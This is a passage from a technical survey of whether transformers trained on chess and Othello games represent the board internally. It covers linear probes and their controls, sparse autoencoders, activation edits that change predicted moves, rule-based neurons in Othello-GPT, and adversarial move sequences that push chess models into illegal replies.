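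The length of sequence that the models could resolve roughly doubled with each layer, as it would if they combined neighbouring steps. A model that simulated the steps in order would get through only about one more step per layer. As a shortcut, some models first worked out in their early layers whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then computed the rest by combining steps.

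Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy dropped steeply beyond that. Those that used the odd-or-even shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences. In some cases, the only difference between a model that learned the shortcut and one that didn't was the order of the training examples. Two chess models with the same design and the same score on human games might likewise score differently on longer or stranger ones.

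Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation, so a chess model might also track a game well without representing the position after move 10 on its way to the position after move 20. Its middle layers might hold combined moves instead of boards. The experiments covered only rearrangements, so whether chess models work this way is an open question.

### How written steps loosen the limits

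As the first section noted, writing down intermediate positions lets a transformer get past the fixed-depth limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proved that the gain is small if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a finite number of states can solve. Chess without its counters and repetition rule has a finite number of board states, so writing the position after each ply is enough in principle to track the board.

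The proofs work much like a person following a game on paper. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, the transformer writes the current state in its tokens and carries out one step of the computation at a time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) cites a more general result, that if a simple computer can solve a problem, a transformer can solve it by writing a number of tokens proportional to the number of steps the computer takes.

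These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Writing out the board after every ply also takes many tokens. At one token per square, it takes about 4,400 for a human game of average length and 21,000 for an average random game. A model that did this under *ChessArena*'s limit of 16,384 tokens would run out of tokens before the end of the random game.

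## Reading the board from a model's activations

Researchers can look for the position in a model's activations with probes, the small classifiers introduced in the first section. Probing avoids the trouble with FEN because the model doesn't have to write anything down. But it requires access to the activations, so outside researchers can't use it on models whose weights are private.

### Training and testing a probe

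Most board probes read the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that every layer updates. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on game records without changing its weights, and save the activations after one layer.
2. Choose which tokens to read. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use UCI moves with one token per square and read only the last token of each move, because the move is incomplete until then. For `e2e4` this is `e4`, and for the promotion `a7a8q` it is `q`.
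3. Use a game program to label each square. Chess needs 13 labels: empty, or one of six pieces for either side. Othello needs three.
4. Train a classifier for each square to predict its label from the activations.
5. Test the classifiers on games that they did not see in training.
6. Repeat the training and testing with controls, to find out how well a probe can do without help from what the model has learned.

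A linear probe for square $i$ computes

$$P_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_i h),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $W_i$ is a table of weights. Each label gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the chess models of Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, $h$ has 512 numbers, so a probe has 13 × 512 = 6,656 weights for each square. A nonlinear probe adds a layer in between, which lets it combine activations in more complicated ways.

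The choice of test positions matters because positions one ply apart are nearly identical. Splitting individual positions at random can put positions from the same game in both the training and the test data. Karvonen avoided this by training the probes on 10,000 games and testing them on 10,000 others.

The usual control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still contain some information about the moves, so a probe can do better than chance on it. The relevant measure is therefore how much better the probe does on the trained model than on this control.

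A second control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed this control for probes of grammar. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, there is no way to tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

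This control measures different things depending on how the experimenter randomises the labels. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe had a fixed pattern to memorise. A chess version could assign every UCI move a random number from 1 to 13 and train the probe to predict the latest move's number. Shuffling the real boards among positions is simpler, but then the probe can learn only how common each piece is on each square. If the experimenter shuffles boards only among positions at the same ply, the score shows how much of the board a probe could predict from the stage of the game.

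### Othello and the labels "mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network whose 60 tokens stand for the squares where a player can place a disc. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%. To check whether the model had memorised games, they trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

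They then probed for black, white and empty squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later probed the random-games version with different labels (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). The table shows accuracy at the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | 73.3% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
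| Nonlinear, Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | 74.6% | 90.6% | 98.3% |
| Linear, Nanda and colleagues | Mine, yours, empty | 37.0% | – | 99.6% |

With the first set of labels, the linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation when they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is.

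This change matters because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's color from whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let $r$ be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when $rt = 1$ and white when $rt = -1$. Suppose the network encodes $r$ and $t$, and a linear probe computes the score $ar + bt + k$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs occur at $(r,t) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Their scores add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. White discs occur at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their scores also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a nonlinear one can multiply $r$ by $t$.

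The low linear scores fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but was at chance on the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. Li and colleagues measured 79.6%, and Nanda and colleagues got 75.0% with the same labels.

The 37.0% in the table is hard to interpret, because always answering "empty" would score about 53%, and a properly trained probe should do at least that well on any network. Li and colleagues got about 73–75% on an untrained network, which is a more believable baseline. Nanda and colleagues also report that guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8%.

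Part of the Othello board is easy to read because discs never leave it. Apart from the four centre squares, which are full from the start, a square is empty if its token has not yet appeared, so the network only has to collect the earlier tokens to identify the empty squares. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after just the first layer's attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens. Disc colours are much better evidence that the network tracks the board, since one move can flip several discs in different directions. Probes could also read which discs the latest move had flipped.

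*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes can read the board even from a single-layer Othello-GPT. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the board representation grows stronger as networks get deeper.

The weights of the 64 probes reflect the layout of the board, even though the probes treat the squares as unrelated. When Beckmann and Queloz reduced the directions from Nanda's probes to two dimensions, neighbouring squares landed next to each other and the rows and columns formed a grid. However, neighbouring squares tend to fill up at similar times, which could produce some of this pattern even if the model doesn't represent the board's geometry. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds the structure into the probe by treating squares and colours as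 separate concepts.

### A chess model trained on game records

Nanda's results came from the network trained on random games, and the same techniques had worked poorly on the one trained on championship games. Karvonen suspected that the championship network had too few games to learn from. Far more chess games were available, so he trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The input was PGN text, one character at a time, and the networks were never given the board itself.

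| Network | Legal moves | Squares read correctly | Same network, untrained | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.6% | 99.1% | 75.0% | 6 |
| 16 layers | 99.8% | 99.6% | 74.7% | 12 |

Linear probes could read the board, so training on a large collection of human games was evidently enough for a readable board to form. Accuracy peaked about three-quarters of the way through both networks and then declined, perhaps because the last layers prepare the next character, which no longer requires the whole position. The 16-layer network reached accuracy comparable to the smaller network's peak only at layer 12, although it could in principle have computed the board by layer 6. An experimenter who probes only one layer, or assumes that the same layer works in every model, could miss most of the board.

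Karvonen labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" and trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The labels make no difference when the sets are separate, because "mine" always means white in the first set and black in the second. The benefit comes from training each probe on only one side's moves.

Fixed white and black labels failed in Othello, but Balogh and Jelasity used them with a single set of probes and read 97.0% of squares correctly in a chess network trained on Lichess games. Chess pieces never change colour, so fixed colours may be easier for a network to represent. Experimenters who probe a new model should try both kinds of label before concluding that the model doesn't represent the board.

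As with FEN answers, high accuracy per square guarantees only a much lower accuracy on whole boards. The probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly might have read as few as 74% of boards without a mistake. For the eight-layer network, the minimum is about 42%.

Karvonen also found that the networks encode information about the players' skill. A linear probe on the 16-layer network could tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 in 90.5% of games, compared with 69.3% on an untrained version of the network. In games that began with 20 random moves, the probe classified the player as weak 99.4% of the time. This supports the objection in the previous section that the compression test can penalise a model for picking up evidence of how the players play.

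### Accuracy on empty squares and on pieces

In an endgame with six pieces, a probe that always predicted "empty" would get 91% of squares right. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also report accuracy on piece squares, which are squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one. They trained 12-layer networks on different sets of games and probed the last layer.

| Training games | All squares | Piece squares |
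|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 97.0% | 91.8% |

Measured over all squares, the network trained on 500,000 random games appears to represent most of the board, but its probes were wrong on about ten squares in an average position, compared with about two for the Lichess network. Accuracy on occupied squares fell further behind overall accuracy as games went on, because the probes got worse at locating the remaining pieces while the growing number of empty squares kept overall accuracy high. Giving occupied squares 2 to 20 times as much weight in training brought only minor improvements.

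These figures may understate what the networks encode, because Balogh and Jelasity read only the last layer, where the accuracy of Karvonen's probes had already dropped from its peak. Karvonen's networks also used PGN, which names the pieces, unlike UCI. Given these differences, the gap between 97.0% and 99.6% does not show that one group's networks tracked the board better.

The F1 score is another way to keep empty squares from dominating the result. It combines precision, the share of predicted pieces that are actually on the board, with recall, the share of real pieces that the probe finds. It is high only if both are high. In Karvonen's trained 16-layer network, every type of piece had an F1 score between 0.983 and 0.998, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 in the untrained network. The trained network's high accuracy therefore didn't come mainly from empty squares.

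### Finding board features without labels

A probe can find only what the experimenter has labelled, as the failed search for black and white discs showed. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few features at a time from a large dictionary. The experimenter then checks whether individual features correspond to anything on the board.

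In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and another 500 on Karvonen's eight-layer chess network. They trained them on activations taken after the sixth layer, just before White's moves, with dictionaries of up to 8,192 features. Some features matched single facts, such as the player to move having a knight on f3. Others matched patterns that could occur anywhere on the board, such as a rook threatening a queen.

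They scored the dictionaries in two ways. Coverage takes each possible fact about a square, finds the single feature that detects it best, and averages those features' F1 scores. Reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find features that are at least 95% precise for some fact, then predicts the boards in 1,000 other games from whichever of those features are active. It scores only the pieces, so empty squares cannot raise the result.

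| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage because one feature may represent several facts. For example, a feature for a common arrangement of a castled king and its pawns would help fill in four or five squares when active, but would be a poor detector for a pawn on any one of them.

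These results partly answer the worry that a probe creates the pattern it reports. The autoencoders learned their features without any information about boards, and the near-zero scores on untrained networks show that the later matching step could not produce boards from arbitrary features. But the experimenters still decided which facts to look for, and the table gives the best score from many autoencoders. Linear probes scored higher throughout, so the autoencoders missed some of the information in the activations.

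### Probes on general-purpose models

There is much less evidence about general-purpose models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven familiar model designs, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, but only after training them on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on language did not help, and with less Othello data it often made the models worse.

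Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how the information is arranged as a whole. They looked instead for a linear mapping that would turn one model's activations into another's, and report matches of up to 99%. These matches are good evidence that the models learned similar features, but weaker evidence that those features represent a board. The activations came from the last layer, just before the next-move prediction, and models that predict the same legal moves might have similar activations there even if they don't represent the full board.

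Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, probed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, two models that he had not himself trained on chess. He gave the models a game in PGN and asked them to reason step by step to find the best move. He trained 737 linear probes on Qwen's layer 20 and another 737 on Mistral's layer 30, the layers that gave the best accuracy. Each probe predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3.

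The answer to most of these questions is "no" in nearly every position, so Modenbach generated many random legal games and selected a subset with roughly as many positive as negative examples for each probe. Guessing would then score about 50%, a much lower baseline than in the earlier studies.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% (my bishop on f1) | 96.6% | 100.0% (my king on a8) |
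| Mistral Small 3.1 | 76.0% (my pawn on a4) | 88.7% | 98.9% (your king on a4) |

The balancing did not work for every label. Mistral's best probe had 98.9% accuracy but an F1 score of only 0.875, which is possible only if the king stood on a4 in about 4–5% of the examples. A probe that always answered "no" would have been at least 95% accurate.

Median accuracies of 89–97% still suggest that both models carry a good deal of information about the position, but the missing controls make it hard to say how much. Modenbach does not describe a separate set of test games, an untrained network or shuffled labels. Test games are especially important for models of this size because Qwen's activations have 5,120 numbers per token, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can usually fit any labels on about 5,000 examples. Most of the probes made some mistakes, so the dataset was probably larger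 than that, but the scores could still be inflated.

Probes that are each 96.6% accurate can also produce a board with many errors. If errors were equally common for both answers, each probe would falsely detect its piece in 3.4% of the positions where it was absent. With roughly 700 absent pieces per position, that is about 24 false pieces. Keeping only the most confident answer for each square would remove many of them, but Modenbach was studying how models choose between likely words and did not reconstruct whole boards.

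In one of his examples, Qwen wrote out the position after 18 random moves by each side. It listed white knights on both b7 and d6, although a single knight had moved from d6 to b7. It also listed white bishops on both b2 and e5, although a single bishop had just moved from b2 to e5, and it left out White's queen, which had never moved. These mistakes suggest that Qwen was collecting squares named in the game record without removing pieces from the squares they had left.

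The probes could be picking up the same cues. In PGN, `Nb7` gives the knight's new square, but the text doesn't mark d6, the square it left, as empty, or mention pieces that haven't moved. Of the eight Qwen probes whose scores Modenbach lists, the two weakest were for bishops on f1 and c8, both starting squares. Eight probes are too few to settle the matter. A better test would score the probes separately on squares that a piece had just left and on pieces that had never moved.

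### Other explanations for an accurate probe

A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board on its own. If the activations stored only the list of moves, a probe containing a chess program could replay them and get every square right, even though the model had not computed the board. Linear probes are popular because they can do so little of this computation.

The nonlinear probes in Othello performed a small part of the computation, since they had to combine each disc's owner with the side to move. But they classified only about 74% of squares correctly on an untrained network, so they could not have computed the rest of the board from the moves alone.

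Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) counters that more complex probes are less likely to mislead researchers about what a model has learned. The Othello results give this argument some support, because the first linear probes alone would have led researchers to conclude that Othello-GPT did not represent the board.

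Selectivity does not settle the dispute either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on random labels when they read an untrained model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not isolate the probe's contribution.

A probe could do far better on a trained model than on an untrained network even if the trained model had never computed the position. The trained model might only keep an easily readable record of which piece last moved to each square. A stricter baseline would be the same probe trained on that record, compiled by a program. Only accuracy above this baseline would be evidence that the model had also computed captures and vacated squares.

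The model may also encode the board without using it. Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to predict moves and, at the same time, to make the board readable by a linear probe. With 500,000 random games, this raised the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces from 60.1% to 95.5%, but the share of legal moves fell from 96.3% to 96.1%. If the network used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, such a large improvement should have prevented some illegal moves.

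The evidence from Othello-GPT is more mixed. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the network's most likely moves were first all legal. Early in the game, the correct board usually appeared first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this happened more often as the game went on. The same was true when the probes had to read only the discs that made each move legal. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. The order of the layers can't show whether the network still uses the board in such positions, so researchers also alter the encoded board and observe how the moves change.

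## Testing whether the model uses the board it encodes

Suppose a chess network would next move a white pawn from c2 to c3. An experimenter can change its activations so that a probe reads c2 as empty, without changing the moves in the prompt. If the network uses the encoded board to choose its moves, it should no longer move the pawn, and it might move another piece to c2. If the encoded board is only a by-product, the edit should have no such effect.

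### How to edit an encoded board

A linear probe has a list of weights for each label, such as "my pawn on c2". The list defines a direction. Shifting the activations along it makes the probe more confident that the pawn is there, and shifting them the other way makes it less confident. The edit is

$$x' = x + \alpha p,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations after a layer, $p$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ removes the piece. The test has five steps:

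1. Run the network on a game and record the moves it predicts.
2. Choose a change to the board, and use a game program to find the legal moves on the altered board.
3. Apply the edit at one or more layers while the network processes the last token, then let it finish.
4. Check the new predictions against the altered board and the real one.
5. Compare them with the predictions of the unedited network and, ideally, with the effect of random edits of the same size.

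The altered board must allow different moves from the real one, or a successful edit would look the same as a failed one. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* checks this for every Othello board it tests. It also notes that one edit can combine several changes, because the directions can be added together.

### Edits in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues, who trained Othello-GPT, had only nonlinear probes to work with, and these don't provide a single direction for each label. They instead changed the activations in small steps:

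$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ is the probe's error when the altered board counts as correct. This procedure reduces the error by adjusting the activations while keeping the probe's weights fixed, whereas training a probe adjusts its weights. Nanda and colleagues later found the linear "mine" and "yours" directions, which let them replace the small steps with one addition per layer.

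Both groups scored the edits the same way. If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each row of the table covers 1,000 positions.

| Change to the board | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a position that legal play can reach | Small steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
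| Flip a disc, giving a position that legal play cannot reach | Small steps | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

After an edit, every wrong prediction counts as two errors, since an illegal move takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means the network made a mistake in at most 6% of positions. The results on unreachable positions are especially good evidence that the network uses its encoded board, because no game in the training data contained those positions, so the network could not have memorised which moves to play there.

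The edits worked only at suitable layers. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at layer 4 of 8 and repeating the edit at every later layer. Earlier layers do not encode the board reliably. When they edited only the last layers, probes decoded the new board, but too little computation remained to change the predicted moves. Repeating the edit mattered because the network tended to undo it. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and by the sixth it was back to its original colour. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit.

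Edits also help show whether Othello-GPT still uses the board late in the game, when it often finds the legal moves before its encoded board is fully correct. Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30, and the errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network evidently still uses the board at that stage, perhaps alongside a simpler method that gives it a first guess.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to measure how much a predicted move depended on each disc. In the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as you would expect if it had learned something about which moves are good.

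### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen ran the test on his two chess networks in 5,000 positions. In each position, he found a piece that the network was going to move, subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, and sampled five moves from the edited network. The table shows how many of these moves were legal.

| Network | Altered board, before the edit | Altered board, after the edit | Real board, before the edit | Real board, after the edit |
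|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 85.4% |

The unedited networks scored only about 41% on the altered board, mainly because they kept moving the deleted piece. An edit that discouraged moves by that piece could therefore produce much of the improvement without changing how the network treated the rest of the board.

The last column suggests that the edit did more than that. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone, such as moving a queen to the deleted piece's square. For the eight-layer network, the figure is at least 8.6%. Some of the remaining illegal moves may be side effects of the edit, since deleting the c2 pawn also made the probes less certain about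 other pawns.

Karvonen got these results by editing several layers. He also edited the layers of the smaller network one at a time:

| Edited layer | Moves legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the last layer had almost no effect (42.5%, compared with 41.0% for no edit). The direction for the deleted piece therefore seems to have little direct effect on the choice of move. When an edit in the middle of the network works, it is probably because later layers use the edited board to compute different moves.

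The edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board in the causal sense that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. The chess evidence is weaker, because Karvonen only deleted pieces and did not compare the results with random edits of the same size.

### A board built from local rules

Successful edits show that later layers use the encoded board, but not how the network computed it. A game program would follow each line of discs from the latest move until it reached an edge, an empty square or a disc of the same colour. In 2024, researchers reverse-engineering Othello-GPT concluded that it more likely combines many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

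*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron that activates when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". These four squares form a line, so the rule is often right, but it doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4. If the move was legal because of discs in another direction, those on B4 and C4 may not have flipped, and other neurons have to correct the mistake. A different neuron has to handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

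To find more such rules, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fits a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts how active the neuron is from up to four tests of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing the activity of such neurons with the trees' predictions left the network's accuracy high, while removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

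A finer test removed only the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. If they really implement that rule, the network should lose confidence in H3 when the diagonal makes the move legal, but not when some other line does. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the results were:

| Effect of removing the neurons | Their pattern makes the move legal | Another pattern does |
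|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons clearly contribute to the rules their trees describe, but other mechanisms must support the same prediction, because the move usually kept much of its probability without the neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites later work that found circuits for updating disc ownership across the whole board, so local rules are probably not the full explanation.

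The local rules are consistent with the results of the edits. Some neurons use local rules to compute who owns each disc, and others use the resulting board to compute the legal moves. Editing the encoded board between these two steps would change the predicted moves, however the network had computed the board. How it computes the board matters in practice for unusual positions, where rules that are each usually right could together produce a wrong board.

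### Steering a game towards an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity searched for such failures in chess by choosing the opponent's moves instead of editing activations. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the model plays. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal sequence $s$ after which at least one legal move exists. A single illegal move disproves soundness. Even a very long search without one would not prove it.

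They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training methods. The sets contained 500,000, 2 million or 10 million random games, 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish, or 16 million human games from Lichess. The four methods were:

- Predicting the next token of the game.
- Predicting all legal moves with equal probability.
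- Either of these two, while also training the last layer to make the board readable by a linear probe.

In each test, an attacking program played White and the model played Black, after an opening of ten ply from the model's training games. The attacker made only legal moves, and won if the model replied with an illegal one or wrongly declared the game over. There were five ways of choosing White's moves:

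- **Illegal-move attack:** play the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.
- **Board attack:** play the move that causes the largest error in the board read by the probe.
- **Unlikely moves:** play the legal move that the model considers least likely, a strategy taken from Vafa and colleagues.
- **Random moves:** play any legal move.
- **Model's own moves:** play the legal move that the model considers most likely.

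The illegal-move attack tries every legal move for White and looks at the model's possible replies, searching one move ahead for positions where the model is likely to reply with an illegal move. It was the most successful attack against every model, usually by a wide margin.

None of the 24 models was sound, although those trained on the three largest sets played legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time on ordinary games. The table shows how often each strategy succeeded against one of these models, which was trained to predict the next token of Lichess games. In the last three columns, the games began with random legal moves instead of an ordinary opening. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded differences.

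| White's strategy | Ordinary opening, 10 ply | 20 random ply | 40 random ply | 60 random ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move attack | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Unlikely moves | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Model's own moves | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Board attack | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

In ordinary games, 99.85% of this model's moves were legal. At that rate, it would make at least one illegal move in about 9% of games with 65 replies, so the 10.7% against random moves is not surprising. The 86.4% is far higher than that rate would predict, and it shows that a patient opponent can find a mistake in most games that start from an unfamiliar position.

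The result does not seem to depend on one design or on always playing the most likely move. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests with 24 models based on the Llama architecture, and these models were even less sound. Choosing moves at random from the model's more likely options also made the attacks more successful overall.

### What the successful attacks have in common

A successful attack doesn't always show that the model had a piece on the wrong square. About 70% of the Lichess training games end before checkmate or a forced draw, usually because a player resigns. A model that has learned this may declare the game over after a blunder, which breaks the rules of the test but is little evidence of how well it tracks the board. When White played the Lichess model's preferred moves, Black made an illegal move in only 3.0% of games and wrongly ended the game in 21.2%.

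False endings also account for much of the attacks' success against models trained on random games. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move attack succeeded 97.2% of the time but forced an illegal move in only 44.5% of games. (The published figures for the two kinds of failure do not quite add up to the totals.) Random games never end by resignation, so a false ending from these models is a real mistake about the position. The 86.4% in the table includes both kinds of failure.

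Game length is another complication, because the training games had at most 150 ply and many models became extremely unreliable after that. This particularly affected the models trained to predict all legal moves. The Lichess version had the best record of all on ordinary games, with 99.98% legal moves, but random moves beat it 91.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the model trained to predict the next token. The Lichess all-legal-moves model's games lasted much longer, about 142 ply on average including the opening, so many of its failures probably came from running past the training length. It is still unsound, because soundness covers games of any length, but its failure rate reflects its play in long games more than how well it tracks the board in shorter ones.

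A truly illegal move can still come from a correct board. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven kinds, and only two, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly show a wrong board. Two others were always among the most common. In one, the model chose a piece that could not legally move, for example because it was blocked or could not stop a check. The other included mistakes such as jumping over pieces or castling illegally.

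### Evidence that the move does not depend on the probe's board

Balogh and Jelasity give four reasons for concluding that the board their probes read has little or no influence on the moves most of their models play.

The board attack was weak. It made the probes less accurate, but it caused fewer failures in the Lichess model than random moves did. Training the models to make their boards more readable, as the previous section described, barely affected how many illegal moves they played.

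For each of 10,000 games, they also computed the change to the last layer's activations that would reduce the probe's error and the change that would reduce the error in predicting the move. If a more accurate encoding of the board led directly to better move predictions, the two changes should point in similar directions. The average cosine distances between them ranged from 0.97 to 1.00, where 0 means identical directions and 1 means perpendicular ones, so correcting one error would hardly affect the other.

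Finally, they took the illegal moves that the board attack had forced and checked them against the board read by the probe. For the models trained on the three largest sets to predict the next token, 81–86% of these moves were illegal on that board too. With a probe trained alongside the Lichess model, the figure was 97.7%. These models were therefore playing moves that broke the rules on their own decoded boards. (The paper's text describes the figures the other way round from its table caption, but only the caption fits the argument.)

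### Why reading the last layer may be misleading

The main weakness of this evidence is that all the probes read the last layer. After that layer, the only remaining step turns the activations into probabilities for each token. If earlier layers had already used the board to find a move, the last layer could still contain a readable copy of it that no longer affected the output.

Karvonen's eight-layer network behaves this way. Deleting a piece from the last layer had almost no effect on its moves, but deleting it from the fifth layer worked well. An experimenter who studied only the last layer would have concluded that the network did not use the board it encoded. The comparison is close because Balogh and Jelasity used the same collection of 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen trained his network on.

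*MetaOthello* (2026) found a similar difference in an eight-layer transformer trained on more than one version of Othello. Rotating the activations could switch the network's computation from standard Othello to another version. At layers 1–7, this worked about equally well throughout the game. At layer 8, it worked for the first move but became less effective as the game went on. According to *MetaOthello*, this is because a change at the last layer can relabel the output but cannot redirect the computation that produced it.

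The comparison of directions has further problems. When a model predicts the next token of human games, most of its error comes from favouring one reasonable move when the player chose another. Correcting the board would not reduce that error, so the two directions could be perpendicular even if the model used the board to decide which moves were legal. This objection is weaker for the models trained to predict all legal moves, which also had distances close to 1. But the three distances of exactly 1.000 came from models whose probes were almost perfect, so there were hardly any board errors to correct.

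Moves that are illegal on the decoded board are better evidence against the idea that the model uses the board. But a model that uses a correct board and fails to account for a pin would also play such moves.

The lack of improvement from training on the board is harder to dismiss. That training adjusts all the layers, so it could have improved the board that the middle layers use. However, it rewards the network only for having a readable board in the last layer, and the network could learn to compute that board separately from its moves. Models can also encode facts without acting on them. A later section describes some that detect impossible tic-tac-toe boards but play on as usual.

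Balogh and Jelasity write in their summary that the decoded boards have "no causal role" in most of the models, but they never edited a board and observed the effect on the moves. Their results support only a narrower conclusion, that the board in the last layer has little influence on the next move. The Lichess models seem more likely than not to use a board in their middle layers, given how well edits worked in Karvonen's networks, which were trained on the same games. But Karvonen's networks read the games in PGN and the Lichess models read them in UCI, so only a direct test can settle the question.

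### An experiment that would decide

The code, data and models are public, so other researchers could run that test. They would train probes on all 12 layers of the Lichess model, then edit the encoded board at each layer and check the model's moves.

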